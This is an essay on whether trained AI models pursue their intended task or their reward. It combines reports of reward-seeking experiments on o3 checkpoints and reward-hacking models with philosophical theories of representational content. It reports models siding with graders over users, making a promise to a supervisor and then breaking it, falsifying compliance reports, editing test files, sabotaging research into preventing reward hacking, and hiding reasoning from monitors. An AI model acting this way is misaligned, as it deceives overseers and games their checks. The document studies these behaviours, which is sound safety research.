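Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

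This agent had earned plenty of reward, but it aimed at neither the reward nor the coin. Running right had helped it reach the coin in every successful episode, much as taking up more oxygen helped the antelopes reach their pasture. Different parts of the system learned different stand-ins. A second network used in training, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come, and its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

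More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

Varying the coin's position worked because running right no longer always earned reward. It could not have separated aiming at the coin from aiming at reward, since the agent earned reward for reaching the coin wherever the coin was. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that, for this reason, varied training may fail to correct a reward-seeking model.

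### Conflicts stated in the prompt

The simplest way to set the grader against someone else is to describe the conflict to the model. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried this on checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities and without safety training. In one test, the user asks for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones. In one example they give, a late checkpoint disregards the user to satisfy the grader. Across their tests of this general kind, two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts.

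However, a prompt that announces a conflict also looks like a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. If we counted only its choice, we would record a preference for users, even though its stated reason was the graders' reward. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, also recognised the set-up as a test and submitted the code that users preferred.

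The researchers also added notices to short Python exercises, saying that the grader liked one coding style and somebody else liked the opposite. Early and late checkpoints both shifted towards the grader's style. The shift was no larger at the late checkpoint, and its size depended on which part of the prompt the notice was in. Without a reminder to think about the stated preferences, the models often ignored them. The late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which could have hidden an increase in reward-seeking.

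These are good reasons to distrust the method for comparing checkpoints. The researchers also give a weaker reason, that its results contradict their expectation that reward-seeking grows with training. They did find such growth with their other method, but we can't use an expectation to decide which of two measurements to believe.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't avoid these difficulties. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that small models trained towards one preference kept to it when instructed otherwise and wrote plausible justifications for doing so.

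### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test, so that the prompt no longer had to mention a conflict. They used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented documents that treat a claim as true. For each claim they generated about 4,600 documents, including company style guides, training manuals and transcripts of staff meetings. The documents described somebody's preference but never showed an AI model acting on it, because the model might then have just copied that behavior.

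The claims concerned three choices of Python style:

- building a list in one compact expression, called a comprehension, or with an explicit loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop

The researchers chose these because neither option is more correct than the other and nearly every program offers the choice. The documents attributed preferences to four "authorities". The grader was an automated program that scores code during OpenAI's training. The users were developers around the world who work with coding assistants, and OpenAI's leadership represented the model's developer. The fourth was European Union law, in the form of a fictional Digital Code Clarity Act, which served as a control because a model has little reason to follow it when writing code.

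At first the researchers taught each model about one authority at a time, using documents that described what that authority preferred. When they did this with models already trained to please a particular authority, each model's style changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must want to comply with it, and wrote comprehensions. A helpful assistant could reasonably infer, in the same way, that users probably like comprehensions if graders reward them. Writing more comprehensions would therefore be weak evidence that a model seeks reward.

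The solution was to teach two opposed preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, and that another authority $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. Each copy then writes code for the same exercises. Let $p_G$ be the proportion of programs with feature $f$ from the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$, and $p_D$ the proportion from the copy that believes the other authority does. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the log-odds of these two proportions:

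$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}.$$

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the other authority. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model might give both authorities equal weight, ignore both of them or fail to recall the documents.

Log-odds are useful because a proportion near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. A rise from 50 to 73 per cent and a rise from 90 to 96 per cent are both gaps of about 1 in log-odds. The researchers average the gaps over different features and exercises. The result is a matter of degree and is specific to one kind of task and one rival to the grader, so a model could score high when it writes code and low when it chats.

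The method assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 responses for signs that a model suspected the documents were a trick, and found one. This is reassuring, but the search would have missed any suspicion that a model didn't express.

### Models with a known target

To test whether the method could identify a model's target, the researchers trained models whose targets they already knew. They put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in workspaces where documents described conflicting wishes. They told it to favour one authority and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own goal, and trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate the edited runs. This produced one model that pleased the grader, one that pleased users and one that pleased OpenAI's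 leadership.

On short Python exercises, every gap between a model's two copies favoured the authority that the model had learned to please. When the grader was set against users, for example, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in their use of comprehensions.

The user-pleasing model did less well, with an average gap that slightly favoured the grader over users on the other three groups of exercises. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measurement, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the extra training had moved it towards users on all four groups. This is plausible, but it also suggests we should trust a change in the gap more than its sign. If the documents about one authority were more believable than those about another, that might bias a single measurement, but it wouldn't so easily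 explain why the gap changed between two versions of a model given the same documents.

The researchers also asked the models directly what each authority preferred. After learning about EU law and OpenAI's leadership together, the leadership-pleasing model answered correctly about EU law only 27 per cent of the time. After learning from the same EU documents alone, it was right every time. Of the answers examined more closely, about 18 per cent recalled both preferences correctly, considered what the leadership would want to hear, and gave the leadership's preference anyway. So a model's answers about what it has learned can also depend on whom it is trying to please.

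### Promises kept and broken in o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in the same capabilities training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions per pair, and tested the copies on 14 groups of coding tasks. Between the early and late checkpoints, the average gap in the grader's favour grew against users, leadership and EU law. The gaps between those three authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authorities in general.

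The increase was clearest on short Python exercises and on a task about promises. Some other tasks showed little sign of it. When the researchers set the grader against users on coding problems that included an ethical dilemma, they estimated only a 17 per cent probability that the gap had grown.

Because quotation marks matter little to anyone, a second version of the experiment tested honesty instead. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the assistant can complete a coding task only with a restricted file-editing tool. To get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it.

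| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The early gap is about 0.7 in log-odds, and the late gap is about 4.2. In one run, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the fact that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and the inference that the grader would run unit tests. It ended with a decision to make the promise and break it. The checkpoints differed in a similar way in a second scenario, where the assistant could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a compliance report.

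The late checkpoint usually went against leadership's wishes in both conditions. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the checkpoint mostly kept its promise and left the coding task unfinished, even though leadership supposedly wanted it done. If we treat leadership's wishes as the intended task, this comes close to Turner's choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward, although the model only believed that a reward was coming.

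At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents also made broken promises much rarer than before any document training, probably because they contained so much text about honesty. The late checkpoint's 87 per cent was close to its original rate, so nearly all of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps it had already learned that graders reward finished tasks. Since both sets discuss honesty and finishing tasks, a general reminder about honesty doesn't explain the difference between the two copies. But neither 87 nor 9 per cent is an estimate of how often the original checkpoint would break a promise in ordinary use.

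A later checkpoint might also show a larger gap because it recalls the documents better. Late checkpoints did mention the documents' claims more often in their reasoning. The researchers therefore looked only at responses that recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly, and the average gap in the grader's favour still grew. This check is limited, because on ten of the 14 task groups it kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's responses. The trend also held when they compared responses of similar length and when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds.

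The researchers have not directly tested whether the idea of a grader is more closely connected with code than that of a user or an executive. If so, a model that has become a better programmer might think of graders more readily without caring more about reward. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code. They doubt this explanation because the gap also grew in scenarios about shutdowns, accounting and sabotage, but those tasks also involved writing code.

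All of this evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. It applies to o3's checkpoints before safety training, not to the version OpenAI released.

### What a model learns by cheating

Redwood Research had separately trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on coding tasks that rewarded only passing tests. Both learned to edit the test files. A model could do this out of narrow habit, without aiming to satisfy graders in other ways. Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same documents about coding style and compared them with the originals on short Python exercises.

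The experiment measured how far each model's use of comprehensions shifted towards the grader's preference, averaged over the three rival authorities. Training to reward-hack raised this shift from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention test files, so a habit of editing those files can't explain why the models became more likely to write lists the way they thought a grader liked. In the behavioural selection model's terms, these models had acquired something closer to a general motive than to a local exception. Redwood Research also had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b version had absorbed its training more deeply and reasoned more openly about reward, which is consistent with its larger increase.

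Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models rewarded for overt reward hacking go on to behave badly in situations unlike their training. Meinke, the senior author of the o3 experiments, points to one result of that work, in which the model aimed to sabotage research into preventing reward hacking so that future instances of itself could get reward more easily. Meinke takes this as mild evidence that the model had come to value reward in general, not only reward in the current episode. If so, the model differs from a fitness-seeker that pursues only its current score, and developers couldn't assume that its interest in reward would end with the episode.

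*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment rose as models began to reward-hack, but not in training runs where models never learned to hack. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the increase was much smaller, and the models scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked.

This result supports the underdetermination argument's premise that reward for an output doesn't favour one target over another when both call for that output. Suppose the coding assistant earns 1 for a patch that hard-codes the answer the test expects. In one training run its prompt doesn't mention such tricks, and in another it is told it may use them. The patch and the reward are the same, but the first assistant may learn to work against its developers for the sake of the score, while the second may learn only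 to do what it has been allowed to do. A list of rewarded outputs would therefore leave out how the model understood what it was doing, which affects what it becomes. The result also suggests that developers can influence the target without changing the grader.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to produce the protective belief with synthetic documents instead of a prompt. Afterwards the model said that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, held to this under hostile questioning and in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably. Yet the documents did not protect it from the wider misalignment, so a model can evidently profess a belief that doesn't guide it as the experimenters hoped.

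If the contrastive method finds no gap, the model may not aim to satisfy its grader, or the documents may have given it a belief that it can recite but doesn't use. A large gap is less ambiguous, because a belief that had no influence on the code wouldn't have made the two copies write differently.

### Traces of the grader inside the network

Researchers can also look for representations of the grader in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a pattern in these numbers, such as one that tends to occur when the text concerns grading. It can detect that a model represents its grader even when the model's output doesn't mention the grader.

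Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of it not put into words. Awareness of the grader increased during training, varied between groups of coding environments, and was lower in deployment settings. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor found signs of such awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

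A probe could detect a state that has no effect on behaviour, so the more interesting experiments change the activations. Anthropic suppressed a model's internal representation of grading and found that the model communicated differently in coding environments. Højmark and colleagues add that the intervention lowered the reward the model earned in training. They also report that the model represented easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and that this difference grew during training.

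These findings support the first half of the definition of a reward-seeker, that the model represents its grader, and partly support the second, that this representation guides its behaviour. But a model can change how it communicates without changing what it aims at. A learner driver who exaggerates each glance at the mirrors is aware of the examiner, and would exaggerate less if they forgot the examiner was there. They may still care far more about not hitting anyone. To learn whether the assistant is like this driver, we would have to suppress its awareness of the grader in a case where the high-scoring patch leaves the page broken, and see whether it then fixed the page.

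If we extend Neander's theory to models, a perceptual state about grading should occur in response to signs of grading. This fits Anthropic's finding that the state was less common in deployment than in training. When the state is absent, the model might do the task for its own sake, or it might follow habits that it acquired while thinking about graders.

Evidence from inside the network may become more important as written reasoning becomes less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the newer model as one of the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking.

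### The grader's opinion and the recorded number

The documents in the o3 experiments described a program that gives higher scores to certain code. A model that believes them could want the grader to judge its code favourably, or it could want the high score that follows, or it might even want the weight update that comes after the score. Meinke says the work was not meant to separate these aims. It distinguishes a model that thinks about the grading process and optimises for it from one that merely takes actions that earn high reward. A model that aims at approval, in the sense of a grader's predicted verdict, and a model that aims at reward both belong to the first group.

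The contrastive method could probably be adapted to distinguish aiming at the grader's approval from aiming at a high recorded score. One copy of a model would be taught, through documents, that the grader considers comprehensions better code than loops, but that a fault in the scoring program records higher numbers for loops. The other copy would be taught the reverse. A model that aimed at approval would write whichever form the grader preferred, while one that aimed at the score would write whichever form the fault favoured. Cohen's box and camera pose a similar choice, but this experiment would only require writing documents and would not give the model access to the camera.

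The other side of the comparison is mixed too. The documents about users describe which style developers like and more often accept into their projects, which is a form of approval. The exercises are tasks such as writing a function that picks out names beginning with A, and either style of code does this equally well. So the style experiments show whose preferences influence the model more when either style would complete the task, but they don't show that the model would sacrifice the task. The test with the promise comes closer to showing this, because the assistant can't both keep its word and finish the work. None of these results measures how much a model aims to please a human rater, because the grader in the documents is a program. The studies of sycophancy address that question more directly.

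Højmark and colleagues also don't try to distinguish a schemer, which wants reward only as a means, from a model that wants high scores for their own sake. They could test for a difference by adding documents that say high-scoring models will be retrained from scratch. The schemer should then stop trying to match the grader's preference in quotation marks.

### The same disposition from different histories

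The contrastive gap measures what a model is now disposed to do, and models can acquire the same disposition in different ways. The grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b learned to favour graders by imitating transcripts, with no reinforcement learning at that stage. The late o3 checkpoint developed its large gap through reinforcement learning. This difference doesn't matter if a policy's target is whatever it would pursue when circumstances change. But if the target depends on what training selected the behaviour for, as on a teleosemantic view, two models with equal gaps could have different targets.

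The comparison between checkpoints gives some evidence about the model's training history, because the gap grew as o3 received more reward training, but there is more than one possible explanation for that growth. Training may have strengthened the model's attention to the grader's tastes because that attention repeatedly earned extra reward. Or training may have made the model better at understanding its own situation, with greater sensitivity to graders as a side effect.

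An experiment could help decide between these explanations. Developers could train two copies of one early checkpoint on the same coding tasks. The first copy's graders would have varying tastes in style, which the model could work out from clues in the files, while the second copy's graders would reward only working code. If the gap grew in the first copy and stayed flat in the second, that would be evidence that training had selected the sensitivity because it earned reward. If the gap grew equally in both, the side-effect explanation would look more likely, since knowing a grader's tastes would not have earned the second copy any reward.

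## Whether there is a single right answer

For most of a model's training, completing the task, getting the rater's approval and receiving reward occur together, so the training history doesn't rule out any of the three as the model's target. Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what a frog's brain represents as the frog snaps at a fly. Some philosophers add a principle that selects one candidate, while others combine the candidates or deny that exactly one of them has to be right.

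### Outcomes that a system reliably achieves

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) asks which contents of a frog's signal explain the frog's behaviour, and gives little weight to intuitions about what the signal means.

1. Find the outcomes that the system achieves robustly, meaning from different starting points and despite disturbances.
2. Keep the outcomes that help explain why the system still behaves this way, because natural selection or learning favoured them or because they kept the organism going. Shea calls these outcomes task functions.
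3. Find the correlations between the system's inner states and the world that directly explain how it achieves its task functions. These correlations give the states their content.

The frog's task function is to catch a fly at a certain place. The second step rules out "small and black", because those properties don't nourish a frog. It also rules out "something that promotes fitness", which only restates that selection favoured the behaviour. The third step rules out the retinal image, since the signal's correlation with the image explains a catch only because the image correlates with a fly.

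Shea finds no basis for choosing between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and calls the indeterminate content "flyish". Shea doesn't consider this a failing, because nothing in such a simple system would support the distinction. A more varied history can make content more definite. Many animals have an inner quantity that rises with the number of things in front of them. If an animal has learned to choose the larger of two collections across many kinds of object, only number explains all its successes. If evolution had shaped the same mechanism only for following the larger shoal of fish, the quantity would represent the number of fish.

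Shea's case studies come from brains, so applying the steps to the coding assistant goes beyond them. The assistant robustly produces mended pages, passed tests and high scores. Shea excludes fitness at the second step, but that step does not exclude reward here. The phrase that merely restates the history of training is "gets reinforced". A recorded score is a separate event that causes the weight update, and a fault could leave a high score on file with no update following it.

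Reward also remains a candidate after the third step. Neander required a signal's content to be among its causes, so the assistant's perceptual states couldn't represent future reward. Shea requires only that the signal correlate with its content. If a frog's cell fired at patches of light on the ground where prey usually landed a moment later, it would represent the prey. By the same reasoning, one of the assistant's states could represent a reward that hasn't arrived yet.

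The first step may not give us a way to choose, even if the assistant still mends the page when we break the tests, which would seem to make mending the more robust outcome. A frog in a pond full of pellets doesn't robustly catch flies, yet Shea still gives its signal a fly-related content. The disturbances that matter must therefore be roughly those the system has normally had to cope with, and a broken test suite may be as foreign to the assistant's history as pellets are to the frog's.

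### What training makes count as success

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* applies Shea's framework to language models. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most keep writing "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict text succeeds if it answers "Warsaw", because that is still the most likely next word. A model trained with human feedback to answer questions properly fails if it gives the same answer.

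The example doesn't separate truth from approval. A rater who hasn't heard the news would approve of "Warsaw" and reward it. The paper would still call the answer a failure, but only because it assumes that human feedback selects answers for being appropriate, not for being approved.

The paper also proposes an experiment for deciding between two candidate contents of a network's state. Researchers would alter the network so that the state matched the first candidate more closely, then alter it to match the second, and see which change made the network more successful. The paper describes a partial precedent, in which researchers pushed a model's internal activity away from a city's true coordinates and the model got worse at naming the city's country. But that model had learned only to predict text, so whether its answers were true was the wrong measure of its success.

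The choice of measure would matter even more for the coding assistant. Suppose researchers adjust state D, which occurs when the assistant reads code that can take a payment twice, and get these hypothetical results.

| Change to D | Pages mended | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85% |
| Closer match to the real fault | 90% | 88% |
| Closer match to what the tests detect | 81% | 95% |

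If success means mending pages, the first change helps more and D is about the fault, but if it means passing tests, the second helps more and D is about what the tests detect. We can use the experiment to find out what D represents only after we have decided, on other grounds, what the assistant's task is.

Shea reduces the number of possible answers by requiring the contents of a system's states to fit together. In one of his examples, a part of the brain judges moving coloured dots, sometimes by colour and sometimes by motion. One state might mean that most of the dots are red, or that red covers the most area. A second state, which registers the rule in force, might mean that reward depends on the number of dots or on the area. Shea allows both states to be about number or both to be about area, but a mixture would be a poor explanation of how the system makes its choices. This requirement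 favours reading the assistant's states as all about the shop or all about the grader. In a situation that never arose in training, the two readings differ on which patch would be a mistake, and neither predicts which patch the assistant will write.

### The property that explains the others

Artiga starts from Millikan's theory and adds a rule for choosing among the conditions that helped a signal's user to succeed. The content is whichever condition best explains why the others occur together. For example, dragonflies have neurons that respond to small moving targets and guide the insect towards them. Suppose all the prey are mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why the target is small, winged and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is winged or nutritious. Under this rule, the neurons therefore represent a mosquito. Similarly, honeybees cool their nests with a liquid that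 evaporates. Being water explains both why it is liquid and why it evaporates, so the bees represent water.

Artiga doesn't apply the rule to trained models, but the rule gives a clear answer for the coding assistant. The mended page helps to explain the passed tests, the approval and the score. The passed tests and the approval help to explain only the score, and the score explains none of the others. By this rule, the content is the mended page, which is the intended task.

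Unfortunately, the rule was bound to favour something early in the causal chain. Artiga devised it to choose among several properties of one thing, such as an insect, and relied on Millikan's theory to choose between near and far links in a chain. The candidates for the assistant's target are successive effects, and earlier effects usually explain later ones. The rule would therefore also favour "the patch changes the line that takes the payment" over the mended page, because that change explains the mended page too.

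Training on a mixture of tasks weakens the answer further. Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and none of these insects explains the presence of the others, so Artiga accepts a content like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", or roughly "bug". For an assistant trained on payment bugs, labels and menus, the content would be a similar list, which we might summarise as "doing what the prompt asked".

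Artiga says that a toad snaps at cardboard because it wrongly represents a fly. If the assistant aims at mended pages, we should likewise explain a bad patch as a failed attempt to mend a page. That explanation works when the assistant has misread the code, but not when it has written the patch to fool the tests. Artiga's rule can therefore give the assistant a definite target without helping us predict what it will do in cases that training never separated.

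### Small, dark, moving food

Nicholas Agar avoids choosing between the candidate contents by combining them, so that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". The signal is false when a pellet triggers it, because the pellet isn't food. It would also be false if something triggered it in the presence of a dead fly, because the fly isn't moving.

Artiga objects that content must be plausible as well as determinate. As Neander remarked, a theory on which every mental state meant "today is Tuesday" would be determinate. Agar's phrase is much more plausible than that, but adding every property that helped the frog gives something like "black, small, nutritious, unpoisoned, fitness-enhancing fly", which no biologist would use.

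The corresponding target for the coding assistant is a page that is fixed, approved and rewarded. This is an attractive description of ordinary episodes, where a patch would rarely lack any of the three. But suppose a faulty test gives a score of 0 to a patch that fixes the page and 1 to a patch that leaves it broken. Neither patch satisfies the compound aim, so knowing that the assistant has this aim isn't enough to predict which one it will choose.

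This difficulty is worse for an aim than for a perception. A frog's signal can be false, but an assistant with two patches that each meet only part of its aim still has to act. We would also need to specify how much weight each part has, and the assistant's training doesn't determine this if the parts always occurred together.

A compound aim predicts distinct behaviour when the assistant has achieved one part of it and could still achieve the other. Suppose its patch scores highly but leaves the page broken, and another hour's work would fix the page without lowering the score. An assistant that wanted only reward would have no reason to do that work. Now suppose it has fixed the page but a faulty test still fails, and it could spend the hour persuading the developers to repair the test. It would have no reason to do so if it wanted only a working page. An assistant with the compound aim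 would do the extra work in both cases. Testers could set up both cases, though an assistant with a habit of tidying up might behave the same way.

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, treats the frog's signal as having several separate contents at once, each with its own standard of correctness. Together these standards form what Bergman calls a "mosaic" of norms. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its signal is correct as a signal of a speck but incorrect as a signal of an insect. Agar's single compound content doesn't allow this mixed result.

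The mosaic works only if its contents complement one another. A signal couldn't usefully mean both that there is an insect and that there isn't. The assistant's three candidates meet this condition in ordinary training, where one patch could satisfy them all. When the test is faulty, the honest patch and the rewarded patch meet different standards. We can describe exactly how each patch falls short, but we can't predict which one the assistant will submit.

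### A choice of description

Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, compares a frog that lived before there were BB pellets with a descendant that is about to meet its first one. Their signals are identical and selection shaped them in the same way, so on a teleosemantic view they have the same meaning. That meaning could be "food" or "food or BB". Allen notes that the word "or" has no counterpart in the frog, which doesn't use its signal to reason about alternatives. Probably no English phrase matches the signal exactly, and we would need a theory of content to say which comes closest. This is circular, because the frog was supposed to help us choose that theory. Allen concludes that nobody can settle the matter in "a practical vacuum", and that the real test of a theory is the success of the sciences that adopt it.

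Biologists leave details out of their translations of animal signals when this suits their explanations. Vervet monkeys and chickens give alarm calls about birds of prey only when others of their kind are there to benefit, but biologists translate the call as "avian predator present", with no mention of the audience. Suppose the coding assistant looks for bugs carefully only when it sees signs of grading. An engineer who wants to know how it finds bugs can describe one of its states as "bug here" and ignore the grader, but a safety tester who wants to know what it does unobserved has to take the grader into account.

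People who study networks disagree about what a representation is. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Some researchers count any state that carries information about something as a representation of it. Others also require the information to be useful for the system's goals and in a form the system could use, and others require the system to actually use it. One researcher might find information about grading in a network's activations and report that the model represents its grader. Another might remove that information, find that the model still produces the same patches, and deny that it represents its grader. The two might only be using the word "represents" differently.

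Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, apply two theories of content to the proposal that a brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and corrects its errors. They use Millikan's theory for the signals that carry the predictions and errors, and explain the content of the brain's models of the world by their resemblance to the world. Allen also thinks that rival theories may be complementary, with some explaining how a signal came to control behaviour and others explaining what an animal does from moment to moment. We could therefore consistently say that training selected the assistant for fixing pages and that it now acts to raise its score. But a developer's purposes don't affect whether the shop will charge someone twice tomorrow, and pluralism about content doesn't justify choosing the more comforting answer to that question.

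In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John attribute a stronger view to Daniel Dennett, that there are no deep facts about function anywhere, and so none about content. Steve illustrates it with limbs that once helped an animal balance or gather seeds and slowly became useful for gliding. There was no precise moment at which gliding became their function, but we can still predict the animal better by taking the limbs as a sign that it may glide than as a sign that it needs to fit into small spaces.

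According to Steve, most philosophers would accept this about a hammer, whose function depends on what people intend to do with it, but not about a heart. The coding assistant resembles both, because developers made it for a purpose and training shaped it according to the results it produced. Shea allows a designer's intentions to supply a task function, which would make fixing the page one of the assistant's functions whatever happened in training. But a designer's intentions can give a thing a definite function without giving it aims, as they do with a hammer.

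If Dennett is right, the assistant's target is whatever goal we can best use to predict its behaviour. As long as the task and the reward call for the same patches, attributing either goal predicts equally well, and neither attribution is truer. To compare them, John suggests treating something as optimised for a goal if mentioning that goal makes its description much shorter. For example, saying that a network was trained to win at Go conveys much of what is in its weights without listing them all.

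We can try this on a model that earned every reward in the thousand-episode example, where 30 episodes rewarded something other than the correct answer. One description is "gives the correct answer, except in these 30 episodes". Just identifying the 30 takes about 191 bits, or the answers to 191 yes-or-no questions. Another description is "gives whatever the grader rewards", which has no exceptions but must include a description of the grader. The second is probably shorter for a developer who already has the grader's code, but the first may be shorter for a customer who has never seen it. John accepts that the comparison depends on what we already know. This fits Dennett's view, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to measure the assistant's real goal.

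### Letting the science decide

Neander and Schulte share Allen's distrust of intuition but think that the science of animal vision can settle the frog's case. Schulte rejected "frog food" on that basis in *How Frogs See the World*. Neander adds that a frog snapping at a pellet shows no sign of malfunction, because its visual system is doing what its design makes it do.

Allen doubts that scientists need an answer about frogs, since they don't disagree about how to translate these signals and have no particular use for a translation. The two sides may be explaining different things. One may be explaining how a frog's brain picks out a target, which requires mentioning size and movement, and the other why frogs have such a brain, which requires mentioning food.

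Bergman argued in an earlier paper that the best explanation for this long disagreement is that the signal has no single definite content. Neander and Millikan differ even about which answer a successful theory ought to give. But their disagreement is weak evidence for Bergman's view, because people can disagree for a long time about something definite if they lack a good way to check it. Millikan's *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024) questions whether the theory's plausibility should depend on a definite answer about the frog.

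The case for letting science decide is stronger for trained models than for frogs, because developers want to use the answer to predict what a model will do when a test is wrong or nobody is checking. An explanation that covers those cases may give different answers for different models. We have to mention the end of the level to explain why the agent trained on CoinRun ran past the coin, and the late o3 checkpoint's beliefs about its grader to explain why it kept or broke its promise.

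This view therefore connects a model's content with its behaviour more closely than Shea's or Artiga's does. Its drawback is that we can't determine the content from the training history alone. Two models with the same history could need different explanations, and we may not know which explanation is right until an experiment distinguishes between the candidates.

### Definite behaviour without definite content

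A trained model has definite behavioural dispositions even if theories of content can't settle whether it aims at the task or the reward. Once training ends, its weights fix the probability of each response to a given prompt, including prompts unlike anything in training. Similarly, a frog that snaps at every pellet has a definite disposition, whatever its signal means.

Manolo Martínez describes a speck that crosses a frog's view too fast for any frog to catch but still triggers the signal. Frogs have no history of success with such specks. Many rules for connecting signals with places fit every catch frogs have ever made but give different places for this speck. Bergman compares these rules to addition and an artificial rule that matches it for numbers below 57 but not for larger ones. We can't tell from past successes which rule gives the signal its meaning here, yet the frog will still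 send its tongue in a particular direction.

The coding assistant can get into a similar position. Suppose its patch has passed and the developers have stopped scoring its work, and it then learns that the patch is slowly corrupting last year's sales records. Nothing like this happened in training. One assistant might report the damage 95 times in 100, and another with the same training record might report it only 10 times. We could know both figures and still disagree about what either assistant's states meant during training. Shea notes that psychologists often have disputes of this kind, such as whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track those people's actions. Such disputes often continue after the psychologists agree about how the infants respond and behave.

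A model can also have definite dispositions without having a single aim. An assistant might fix payment bugs even when this lowers its reward, but exploit faulty tests whenever the task is only to clean up the code. We may then have to identify its target separately for each kind of work, and possibly for each way of wording the request.
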